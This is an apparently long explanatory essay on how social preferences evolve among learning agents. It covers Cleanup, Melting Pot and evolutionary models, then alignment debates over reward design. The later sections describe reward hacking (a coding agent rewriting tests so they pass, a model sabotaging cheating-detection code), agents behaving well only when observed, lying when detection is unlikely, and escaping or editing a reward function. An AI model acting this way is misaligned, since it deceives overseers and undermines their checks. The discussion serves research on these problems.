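In most of the experiments so far, all the agents in a group learned from the same kind of reward. A preference that works in such a group may do badly when some co-players don't share it.

One danger is that selfish partners exploit cooperative agents within a game. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 against a selfish partner, who gets 5. If a designer has fixed the reward, the agent keeps cooperating and losing for as long as it runs. Its preference disappears over generations only if a selection process, such as evolution or a designer who discards poor performers, copies agents according to their payoffs.

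A preference can spread even when others exploit it. In the earlier public goods example, contributors earned less than free-riders within each group, but their share of the whole population grew because most of them were in the richer group. A preference that nobody can exploit can also die out if a more trusting one does better while no exploiters are present.

### Acting on preferences, reproducing on payoffs

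Since the 1990s, economists have used the indirect evolutionary approach to study how preferences evolve. An agent inherits a preference and chooses the action that best satisfies it. The agent then reproduces according to its material payoff, the points that the game itself awards. For learning agents, the material payoff corresponds to extrinsic reward, and evolution corresponds to an outer loop that scores each agent on its own extrinsic return.

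Caring about others sometimes leads an agent to choose the less profitable action, but under these rules it can still benefit the agent if it changes how others treat the agent, or if agents that care tend to meet one another. Dridi and Akçay (2018) summarise the main result in *Learning to Cooperate* and credit it partly to a 2007 paper by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya. Caring about others can be stable if players can see each other's preferences before they act, but if preferences are hidden and players meet random partners only once, selection leads back to preferences that match the material payoffs. In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied the case where preferences are hidden but matching isn't random.

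A small example shows all three situations. Suppose 60% of a population has the guilt preference with a weight of 0.6, and the rest are selfish. An earlier section showed that such a guilty agent cooperates if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to do the same. The average material payoffs are:

| | Guilty agents | Selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible preferences, random partners | 2.2 | 1.0 |
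| Hidden preferences, random partners | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Hidden preferences, like often meets like | 2.5 | 2.0 |

When preferences are visible, guilty agents cooperate with each other and defect against selfish agents, so they earn 3 from the 60% of their partners who are guilty and 1 from the rest. Selfish agents face defection from every partner. This assumes that two guilty agents settle on mutual cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium for them.

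When preferences are hidden, guilty agents can't tell which partners are selfish. They cooperate with everyone, because 60% of partners are guilty too, and the selfish agents exploit them. The guilty share then falls below half, at which point guilty agents expect most partners to defect, so they defect as well and everyone earns 1.

In the last row, an agent meets its own type 60% of the time and a random member of the population otherwise. Guilty agents then have guilty partners 84% of the time, compared with 24% for selfish agents. If the 60% is changed to any other value above 50%, guilty agents still earn more than selfish ones, whatever their share of the population. The preference is the same in every row, so its survival here depends only on what agents can see and whom they meet.

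### Altruism that others can see

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) simulates evolution among agents that know each other's preferences. Each agent inherits an altruism level $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which is the weight it puts on its partner's payoff in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula for prosocial agents. When two agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs, but they reproduce according to their material payoffs. The population of 10,000 starts out completely selfish, and one newborn in a thousand gets a random altruism level instead of its parent's.

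An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when its altruism exceeds $\delta_C = (T-R)/(T-S)$, and with a defector when it exceeds $\delta_D = (P-S)/(T-S)$. When $R + P > T + S$, $\delta_C$ is lower than $\delta_D$, and agents with altruism between the two are conditional cooperators, which cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The usual payoffs of $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$ don't meet this condition, so no level of altruism makes an agent a conditional cooperator. Salahshour and Couzin fixed the other three payoffs at these values and varied $R$, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Defectors dominated when $R$ was below 4, but cooperation evolved when it was above 4, even though the population started out selfish.

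Their mechanism is easiest to see with numbers. At $R = 4.5$, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. These are the average payoffs to the agent in each row:

| | Against selfish ($\delta = 0$) | Against conditional ($\delta = 0.15$) | Against altruist ($\delta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Altruist | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Two conditional cooperators get only 2.6 each because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for them. Salahshour and Couzin assume that agents randomise in such cases, and at this level of altruism each cooperates half the time.

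Each of the three types can be invaded by another. Conditional cooperators can invade a selfish population, since they do as well as selfish agents against selfish partners and better against each other. Altruists can then invade the conditional cooperators, because partners are sure that altruists will cooperate. But selfish agents get a payoff of 5 in a population of altruists, so they can invade it and the cycle starts again. The simulations showed the same cycle. Placing the agents on a grid, where they interact only with neighbours, made the cycles weaker but hardly changed the amount of cooperation.

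The model also covers two milder games. In the stag hunt, altruists took over. In the snowdrift game, where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner, agents evolved to be just altruistic enough to cooperate with everyone. Less altruistic agents did worse because they clashed with each other, and more altruistic ones risked being exploited.

The word "solution" in the paper's title is too strong for the prisoner's dilemma, where selfish agents keep returning and cooperation doesn't evolve at all with the usual payoffs. The result also assumes that agents know each other's altruism exactly. Salahshour and Couzin say this assumption could hold in small groups or where agents have reputations, and they leave uncertainty about preferences to future work.

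The choice of formula matters too. In the previous example, guilty agents could cooperate with each other and defect against selfish agents even with the usual payoffs. Salahshour and Couzin's agents could evolve any level of altruism but not guilt, the preference that would have worked in that example.

### Rewards that evolve in learning agents

Agents in that model know their partner's preference and find the equilibrium at once. Dridi and Akçay's agents have to learn from experience, as reinforcement learners do. Each randomly matched pair plays many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$. Each agent inherits four numbers, one for each outcome of the game. After a round, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its action if the number for that outcome is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Agents reproduce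 according to the material payoff they earn once learning has settled.

Dridi and Akçay show that learning can settle on a fixed pair of actions only if both agents find the outcome rewarding. An agent that assigns a positive value to mutual cooperation and a negative value to cooperating alone can learn to cooperate with a similar partner, but it won't keep cooperating with one that always defects. The agent doesn't need to observe its partner's preference, because it learns the right response from the partner's behaviour.

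They first compared four types of agent:

| Type | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regarding | + | + | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |

The realistic type's rewards have the same signs as the material payoffs. The other-regarding type finds any outcome where it cooperates rewarding, and each of the other three types could invade a population of other-regarding agents. Other-regarding agents survived only in mixtures that included realistic agents, and only if the realistic agents learned to cooperate with them more often than with each other. Realistic agents could also always invade selfish populations. The realistic type, the manipulator or both could be stable, depending on the benefit of cooperation and how often pairs learned to cooperate.

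Dridi and Akçay then let all four numbers evolve freely. Several of the most successful patterns had a positive number for mutual cooperation and a negative one for cooperating alone. Cooperation became more common as the ratio of $b$ to $c$ increased. But the selfish pattern still took up about 15–20% of evolutionary time at every ratio, and it was the most common single pattern at high ratios.

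These results depended on how long partners stayed together. Games of 50 and 150 rounds had similar outcomes, but with only 10 rounds the selfish pattern was the most common at every ratio, because conditional agents didn't have time to learn to defect against selfish ones. Dridi and Akçay's agents can respond to a bad partner, which also explains why the results differ from the public goods calculation. There, contributors gave regardless of what others did, and individual scoring and random matching eliminated all of them.

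Another set of simulations tied the reward to the payoffs, which makes it easier to compare with the hand-written formulas. With the weights renamed to fit earlier sections, the reward was

$$u_i = r_i + w\,r_j + m\,(r_i + c + k)(r_j + c + k) + g\,|r_i - r_j| .$$

Here $w$ is the ordinary weight on the partner's payoff, and a negative $g$ means inequity aversion. The constants $c$ and $k$ keep both brackets positive. If $m$ is positive, the agent values its partner's gains more when it is doing well itself.

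At low ratios of $b$ to $c$, both $w$ and $g$ were negative on average, so an agent's reward fell when its partner's payoff or the inequality between them rose. Above a certain ratio, $m$ jumped to about 0.5, while $w$ and $g$ moved closer to zero but stayed negative. Conditional concern therefore evolved, but a positive weight on the partner's payoff by itself did not. Mutual defection was then partly replaced by outcomes in which one agent cooperated and the other defected, but mutual cooperation did not become more common. This happened because all four outcomes tended to be rewarding for the agents that evolved, so they could settle on any of them.

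The learning rule limits how far these findings apply to the agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Dridi and Akçay's agents repeat actions that bring positive reward, so the sign of a reward matters a great deal. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms compare an action with the alternatives, and adding 1 to the reward at every step of a fixed-length game leaves the best policy unchanged. The advantage of responding to one's partner should therefore carry over more readily than the particular reward signs.

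### Sixteen learners with different morals

Designers can also give the members of one population different preferences and see who gains. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) did this with 16 agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Nothing evolves in the experiment, so it measures exploitation rather than survival.

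There were nine types of agent. Selfish agents learned from the game's payoffs, while the other eight learned from a moral reward instead. Four of the moral types were prosocial:

- Utilitarian agents were rewarded with the two players' total payoff.
- Deontological agents lost 5 points for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in its previous game.
- Equality agents earned more reward the closer the two payoffs were.
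- Kind agents gained 5 points whenever they cooperated.

The other four were antisocial opposites of these. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other types. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw what all the others had done last, picked a partner and played one round.

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority ended up with about 70% cooperation. But prosocial agents generally earned less from the game than selfish and antisocial ones. Evolutionary selection on those payoffs would have tended to remove the preferences that produced the most cooperation.

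The deontological agents earned the least, even though their rule treats cooperators and defectors differently. They learned to cooperate almost all the time and to pick antisocial partners, which then exploited them. Tennant and colleagues explain that the agents lose points only for defecting against a cooperator, so choosing a partner that defects ensures they cannot break the rule.

The agent makes this seemingly self-defeating choice because its reward leaves out its own payoff. If the designer had added the penalty to the game's payoffs instead of replacing them with it, the agent could get 3 from a steady cooperator by cooperating, but at most 1 from a steady defector. The agent would have a reason to avoid defectors and to stop cooperating with them. Tennant and colleagues didn't test this version.

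Some populations also influenced the selfish agent. When most agents had the equality preference, it cooperated nearly 40% of the time. When most were utilitarian, it cooperated at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Equality agents are satisfied with mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, so a selfish agent can't rely on exploiting them. They therefore get a selfish learner to cooperate more than agents that keep cooperating do, though their own populations cooperated less overall.

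### Unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot

Agents that learn together can adapt to each other's habits, so good results in training may not last when they meet strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of tests for this. Researchers can train agents in each game for as long as they like, but not with the co-players used in the tests. The agents can't learn any further during a test.

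The trained agents outnumber the strangers in "resident" tests and are the minority in "visitor" tests, where they may have to follow local conventions. A "universalisation" test fills every place with copies of one trained agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. The score in the resident and visitor tests is the average return of the trained agents alone, so an agent gets no credit for raising a stranger's return.

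Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that shared rewards equally among the players. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In a stag hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random behaviour when playing with strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could easily exploit them. But in Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. In most games, the strangers also earned more when they played with prosocial agents.

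*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite from 21 games to over 50 and repeated the comparison. Prosocial agents again did worse on average and best in Cleanup, but they also did best in several other dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of Harvest and the stag hunt. The stag hunt result was the reverse of the 2021 result, but the algorithms, their settings and the tests had changed in between. Neither experiment gives a reliable ranking for a single game, because the 2021 experiment had only one training run per algorithm in each game and the later one had three.

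Exploitation is only part of the reason prosocial agents did worse. Agapiou and colleagues also point to the laziness that shared rewards can cause. A weaker social preference, or one that depends on how co-players behave, might avoid both problems. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that doing well across the suite would take agents that can balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances. All the shared rewards were written by hand and applied unconditionally, so we can't tell from the results how evolved or conditional preferences would do.

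A high score in Melting Pot isn't necessarily a sign of cooperation either. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed entries to a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams competed on 51 unseen scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required. From the scores, Tešić and colleagues estimated how likely each entry was to have each of seven of these abilities, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions, and how well it did when a scenario didn't require them.

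Higher-scoring entries were stronger in some of the seven abilities, but they stood out for doing well in scenarios that required none of them. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams may have gained their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help much. They also cite the contest's own report, according to which the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular games.

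These ability profiles are rough estimates. Some abilities were needed in only a few scenarios, the labels recorded only whether an ability was needed and not how much, and the analysis didn't account for differences between the games themselves. An agent may also be able to reciprocate without preferring to. Still, the analysis gives a reason not to use the average score as a selection objective, because a search might improve it without finding more cooperative agents.

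### Writing a condition or selecting for one

Conditional preferences did better than unconditional ones in both evolutionary models, provided that agents could see their partner's preference or learn from its behaviour. A designer can write such a condition directly, for example by having an agent give a co-player's reward a weight of 1 if the co-player cooperated in the last round and 0 if it defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent would then copy the co-player's last move.

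In a larger game, someone has to define cooperation before an agent can respond to it. In Cleanup, an agent that isn't cleaning may be free-riding or taking a break while enough others clean. Guilt depends only on rewards, so it doesn't need this definition, and in the prisoner's dilemma it still leads agents to defect against defectors. With five players it offers less protection, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. A guilty agent compares its rewards with each co-player's separately, so it may keep cleaning because it is ahead of one poor agent, even while a free-rider takes most of the apples.

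Melting Pot instead programs conditions into the behaviour of its test co-players. For Cleanup, it combines trained skills, such as cleaning, with a short hand-written program that makes a co-player clean only if others are cleaning. This works without a conditional reward, but a person has to specify the response in advance.

A search can discover a condition by itself, but only if the candidates meet exploiters during selection. In the table for $R = 4.5$, conditional cooperators earn 2.6 from each other, while altruists earn 4.5 from either type. Without selfish agents, selection therefore favours altruists and removes the only type that could resist exploitation. The shared reward network of Wang and colleagues evolved under similar conditions, since all five players in an episode used the same network. Their results show that the network works when everyone has it, but there was no selection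 pressure to protect it against players with a different reward.

A search that includes exploiters must also score the right agents. When an altruist meets a selfish agent in the same table, their payoffs add up to 5, but when a conditional cooperator meets one, the total is only 2. A search that scores the whole group would therefore select the altruist, even though the exploiter gets the entire payoff. If the search counts only the return of the agents whose preference it is testing, as Melting Pot does, the conditional cooperator scores 1 and the altruist scores 0. The agents also need enough time to respond, since conditional rewards did less well in Dridi and Akçay's 10-round games.

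A preference selected only against agents that always defect may fail against an agent that cooperates just often enough to keep its partner cooperating. A hand-written condition may fail in the same way if its designers had only one kind of exploiter in mind. With either approach, designers can reserve some types of exploiter for testing.

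## What the choice means for advanced AI

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, have a similar dispute about how an agent far more capable than the ones in Cleanup could come to care about people. Designers might write that concern into the agent's reward, a search might find it, or the agent might develop it through learning. Such agents don't exist yet, so the dispute rests mostly on argument, much of it in blog posts and their comments.

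Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has argued for years that designers should concentrate on the reward. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience during life, while the other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this reward. He therefore asks what reward a programmer should write for a hypothetical brain-like AI, one that learns by the same kind of algorithm as the brain.

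### The reward as the point of intervention

A reward function is a very small part of an agent's source code but strongly influences what the agent learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of a board-game program that gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the signs, the same program becomes superhuman at losing. Yet Byrnes complains that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

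Byrnes cites the human reward as evidence that a suitable one exists, since it sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he warns against copying human drives whole, because they also produce bloodlust and status-seeking, and because they normally operate in someone with a human body who grows up in a human culture. Editing them may be hard too. Inequity aversion has separate weights for envy and guilt, so a designer can set envy to zero. But Byrnes thinks that in people, jealousy and the sense of fairness may develop from the same innate reactions, in which case removing one could damage the other.

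In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he expects automated search to play only a small part, adjusting a handful of parameters, such as the learning rate, inside an algorithm that people designed. This is closer to the sweep Hughes and colleagues ran over envy and guilt than to an evolved reward network. He also doubts that an evolution-like search over rewards would produce human-like social instincts. He thinks revenge and the sense of fairness helped people thrive in small groups of hunter-gatherers but would not help an AI selected for inventing better solar cells.

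This doubt applies less to a search that selects for cooperation, as Wang and colleagues' did. But even there, the preference that evolved in Cleanup didn't look much like human guilt.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes describes four kinds of social reward in people and would give an AI only two of them. Sympathy Reward is positive when the agent thinks someone it regards as a friend is feeling pleasure, and negative when it thinks the friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case where the other person is thinking about the agent, so it comes from being liked, admired or given credit. The two he would leave out reverse the signs for enemies, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

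Sympathy Reward resembles the weighted sum from earlier sections, but it counts other people's feelings instead of their apples. Byrnes thinks that Sympathy Reward alone would make a powerful agent ruthless. An agent whose only aim is that people feel more pleasure does best by producing pleasure as efficiently as it can, for example by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. People's objections would matter to it only as a source of displeasure, which the drip removes. This problem can't show up in Cleanup, because players have no action that changes what their co-players find rewarding.

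Approval Reward has a different effect. Byrnes argues that people constantly imagine how they look to those they admire, and that imagined approval is mildly rewarding even when nobody is watching. This grows into pride in being honest or helpful. Pride concerns how a person acts as well as how things turn out, so it can stop someone from drugging people for their own good. The hand-written formulas in earlier sections have no counterpart to Approval Reward because they depend only on what players receive, not on what players think of one another.

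The agent might learn to seek approval by any means. Byrnes suspects that coming across as honest is easier to learn than being honest, because a listener's immediate reaction depends on the impression the speaker makes. He has more hope for an indirect route, in which an agent that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being like them. He admits that this plan looks convoluted and that he is still unsure how the mechanism works in people.

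The two rewards also need suitable strengths. Byrnes reasons that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would produce the ruthless agent and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so some range in between should work. This argument isn't airtight, as he partly concedes. For example, sympathy might need a weight of at least 0.5 before the agent reliably protects people, but override its honesty at any weight above 0.3, in which case no weight would make the agent both protective and honest.

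### When people can't retaliate

A reward function can penalise a lie only if something detects it, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 point and detection subtracts 10. Lying then raises the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. A penalty of 1,000 points lowers that threshold to 0.1%, but an agent much more capable than its overseers might keep its chance of detection below that too. Good conduct among people may depend on their having roughly equal power, which such an agent and its overseers would lack.

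Reciprocity has the same weakness. Take a selfish agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, whose partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for ever. With discount factor $\gamma$, the agent prefers to cooperate when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

that is, when $\gamma \ge 1/2$. If the partner has no way to retaliate, betrayal brings 5 in every round, and no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. An agent with a guilt weight above 0.4 would still cooperate, because its reason for doing so lies in its own reward. The two agents behave alike as long as partners can hit back, so training among equals may not tell them apart.

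Byrnes presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people with unchecked power often start behaving badly. The optimist answers that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash the cartoon character as a result. Byrnes concludes that some motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under a certain kind of set-up.

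That set-up includes an unusual sort of reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and he argues that such rewards teach a capable agent to misbehave when unobserved. Most of the preferences in earlier sections are behaviourist by this definition. He says the brain also rewards thoughts. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels good at that moment, although nothing has happened in the outside world. To copy this, programmers might have to find an agent's concepts of human emotions inside its learned model and connect them to its reward. Byrnes has sketched how to do that but has no working method.

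### Does it matter who writes the reward?

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about neuroscience and AI alignment, thinks the brain's reward is simpler than Byrnes believes. Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* sets out their differences and includes Cannell's replies. According to Cannell, infants learn mainly from a drive for information and a drive for empowerment, which means keeping many options open. He doesn't think the wish for status has to be innate, because a child soon discovers that its parents' beliefs affect what it can do.

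On this view, the choice between designing rewards by hand and finding them by search would matter less than what capable learning requires. An agent in a complex world rarely gets a reward for success, so to learn well it would need something like curiosity and a drive for empowerment, whichever method produced its rewards.

But the argument covers only part of the reward. An agent rewarded for curiosity and for increasing its developer's bank balance might be just as capable as one rewarded for curiosity and sympathy, but it would use its abilities very differently. Cannell agrees that altruism needs its own support in the reward, and he thinks much of the remaining research is to reverse-engineer human altruism and test it in simulated agents. Byrnes finds Cannell's proposals very similar to his own.

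They still disagree about how much a designer would have to write. Byrnes guesses that Cannell expects human social instincts to consist of around five separate reactions, while Byrnes expects about 30. Five might fit into a formula not much longer than the ones in earlier sections. With 30, a designer would have far more weights to set than the two that Hughes and colleagues swept, so automated search would look more attractive.

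Cannell would prefer an AI that aims to empower people. This too is a hand-written social preference, but it is based on other people's options instead of their rewards or feelings. An agent with this goal would not put people on a heroin drip, since a drugged person has few options. Byrnes objects that an agent maximising people's options wouldn't want them to use those options up on things they value. It might replace trust and friendship with a system of automated contracts if the contracts coordinated people better. Cannell answers that designers could have the agent maximise people's power at a fixed date, such as 2048, and leave it indifferent to how they use that power afterwards. Byrnes accepts that a stable goal of this kind would avoid the particular problem he raised.

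A critic in the online discussion of this research expects that studying human prosociality will yield toy models that can't cope with moral dilemmas far from the situations they were built for. The critic argues that people make good overseers because they can handle novel situations, and that being vaguely prosocial isn't enough. Byrnes's account of the brain suggests a partial answer. On his account, an innate drive doesn't have to contain the solution to a dilemma, because in people the learning system works out how to apply the drive.

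The same critic cites how people treat animals other than pets as a sign that prosocial drives fail when power is very unequal. The critic suggests training agents with very different amounts of computing power together to see how stable their prosocial behaviour is. Researchers could try this with hand-written and evolved preferences in games like Cleanup.

### From selection objective to reward to goal

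If an agent learns how to apply a drive, it can also learn to apply it wrongly. Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of failure in trained agents. In outer misalignment, the reward function rewards behaviour the programmer doesn't want, as when a coding agent gets points for passing tests and replaces the tests with ones that always pass. In inner misalignment, also called goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns to pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training.

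Goal misgeneralisation can happen because an agent that plans ahead judges its plans by learned estimates of value rather than by the reward function itself. These estimates match the reward in familiar situations but may differ from it in new ones. The reward can correct an estimate after the agent carries out the plan, but that is too late if the plan was to escape or edit the reward function. Byrnes's clearest example is that many people avoid addictive drugs, which would trigger a strong reward, because they don't want to become addicted. Some addicts take medication that blocks the reward.

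Using an outer loop to find the reward adds another possible mismatch. The reward may differ from the selection objective, and the trained agent's goals may differ from the reward. Biological evolution produced both mismatches. It selected for genes that spread, but it made sex rewarding, and people now enjoy sex with contraception. People also turn down drugs that would give them high reward, which shows that their goals differ from their reward function.

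Cleanup can illustrate the same two gaps. Wang and colleagues selected for the group's total reward, and evolution found a network that seems to reward agents when others have recently eaten. These two goals agree in Cleanup, where eating an apple doesn't slow the growth of the rest. They would diverge in Harvest, where the quickest way to get everyone eating is to pick every apple, after which no more grow. The second gap would appear if agents trained with this network came to value cleaning for its own sake. While waste kept appearing, nobody would notice the difference. But if something else kept the river clean, an agent that valued cleaning would keep firing its cleaning beam at clear water, while one that valued its co-players' eating would have no reason to stay at the river.

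Hand design faces only the second gap, because the designer writes the reward directly. (Either approach can still start from a bad specification, whether of the reward or of the selection objective.)

This doesn't automatically make hand design safer. An outer loop scores what trained agents do, so it discards rewards that lead to poor behaviour in the environments it uses. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, describes many systems as a fast inner loop that may be misguided, constrained by a slow outer loop tied to real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy. Some of the first gap is also useful. In the hunger-thirst world of Singh and colleagues, the best reward penalised thirst, which the fitness function ignored.

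A reward found by search can be overfit to one learner. The search also can't select against failures that don't occur while it runs, and an agent that behaves well only when observed might not fail until after deployment.

### Evidence of the second gap

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the second gap in CoinRun, a simple platform game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian language model, which kept cooperating when it should have defected, is a social example of the same gap.

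A newer experiment shows that rewards alone may not determine which goal an agent learns. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to help detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Cheating earned reward in both cases, so inspecting the reward function wouldn't have revealed the difference. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so the experiment gives little indication of how often this happens in ordinary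 training.

Current language-model agents get their social dispositions from a mixture of written principles and learning. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models are trained. A network first learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic then trains it further on synthetic documents, including stories about Claude, and on examples of an AI behaving well in conversations and tasks. Finally, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance and reinforce the character it wants. In the constitution, Anthropic describes that character in prose and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Among other things, it asks the model to care about the people it deals with and not to join other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. People write these values by hand, but training has to turn the text into a disposition,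 so the second gap can still arise.

### Whose welfare counts

A social preference can carry over perfectly to new situations and still give no weight to people. In the Cleanup and Harvest experiments, "others" meant the other artificial agents in the game. Wang and colleagues' reward network has five inputs, one for each player, so harm to a bystander can't affect its output.

Suppose an action gives each of five agents 1 point and makes a person outside the group lose 8. Selection on the group's total return favours the action, and so does a social preference that gives the four co-players full weight, because both count a gain of 5 and no loss. If the designer adds the person's loss with weight $h$, the agent refrains once $8h > 5$, or $h > 0.625$. With ten agents, the threshold is 1.25. The action then produces a net gain even when everyone is weighted equally, so a designer who wants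 to protect the person has to give the person's loss more weight than an equal gain to an agent.

Better cooperation among agents can make things worse for outsiders. Baker's experiment in Oasis, where two agents often kept a third away from the food, is a small example. The inclusive reward of Rosseau and colleagues weights other agents by the genes they share, so it provides no basis for weighting people, who have no genotype comparable to an agent's.

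Byrnes expects that if an evolution-like search ran in a simulated world of AIs with similar power and reasons to trade, they would develop some sort of social instincts towards one another. Whether they later treated people as allies, as rivals or as something outside those instincts would depend on how their rewards identified another agent, and he thinks nobody could tell in advance. The opposing reply is that agents raised in simulations with realistic human characters would very probably recognise real people as minds too. Even if that is right, recognition doesn't guarantee concern, since people run factory farms knowing that the animals are alive.

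A search could count people explicitly by including the welfare of simulated people in its selection objective and giving its reward network inputs for them. Both gaps would then lie between the objective's score and how a trained agent treats real people.

Designers who write the reward by hand have to decide which beings the AI should care about. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this getting the "moral circle" right. If the circle is too small, the AI may be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. If it is too large, the AI may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He believes human brains rely on innate detectors for things like faces, gaits and voices. These reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, but people differ over flies. Programmers could build similar detectors with existing methods. Byrnes leans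 towards tuning them to people alone, so that animals would fare well only to the extent that people wanted them to. Many would dispute that choice, but a hand-written reward at least makes it visible.

The detectors determine only where concern starts. People sometimes shut out another person's suffering because empathy feels bad, and Byrnes traces this to the same innate drives that produce sympathy. An AI with a Sympathy Reward would have a similar incentive, because it could avoid the penalty if it stopped regarding the sufferer as someone who matters.

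An AI that gives weight to people's welfare also needs to know how they are doing. It can't judge their situations by what it would want itself, as Mohamed and colleagues' agents do with one another, because it may have little use for food or company. It could instead infer people's goals from their behaviour, as Villin and Dimitrakakis's program does.

A hand-written reward may still end up inside an outer loop. If companies keep the AIs that earn the most and replace the others, they are selecting among rewards, even if nobody planned a search. The selection objective would then be revenue, which reflects people's welfare only to the extent that someone pays for it. Byrnes expects competition to favour ruthless, selfish AIs over generous ones, much as scoring each agent on its own payoff eliminated contributors in the public goods game.
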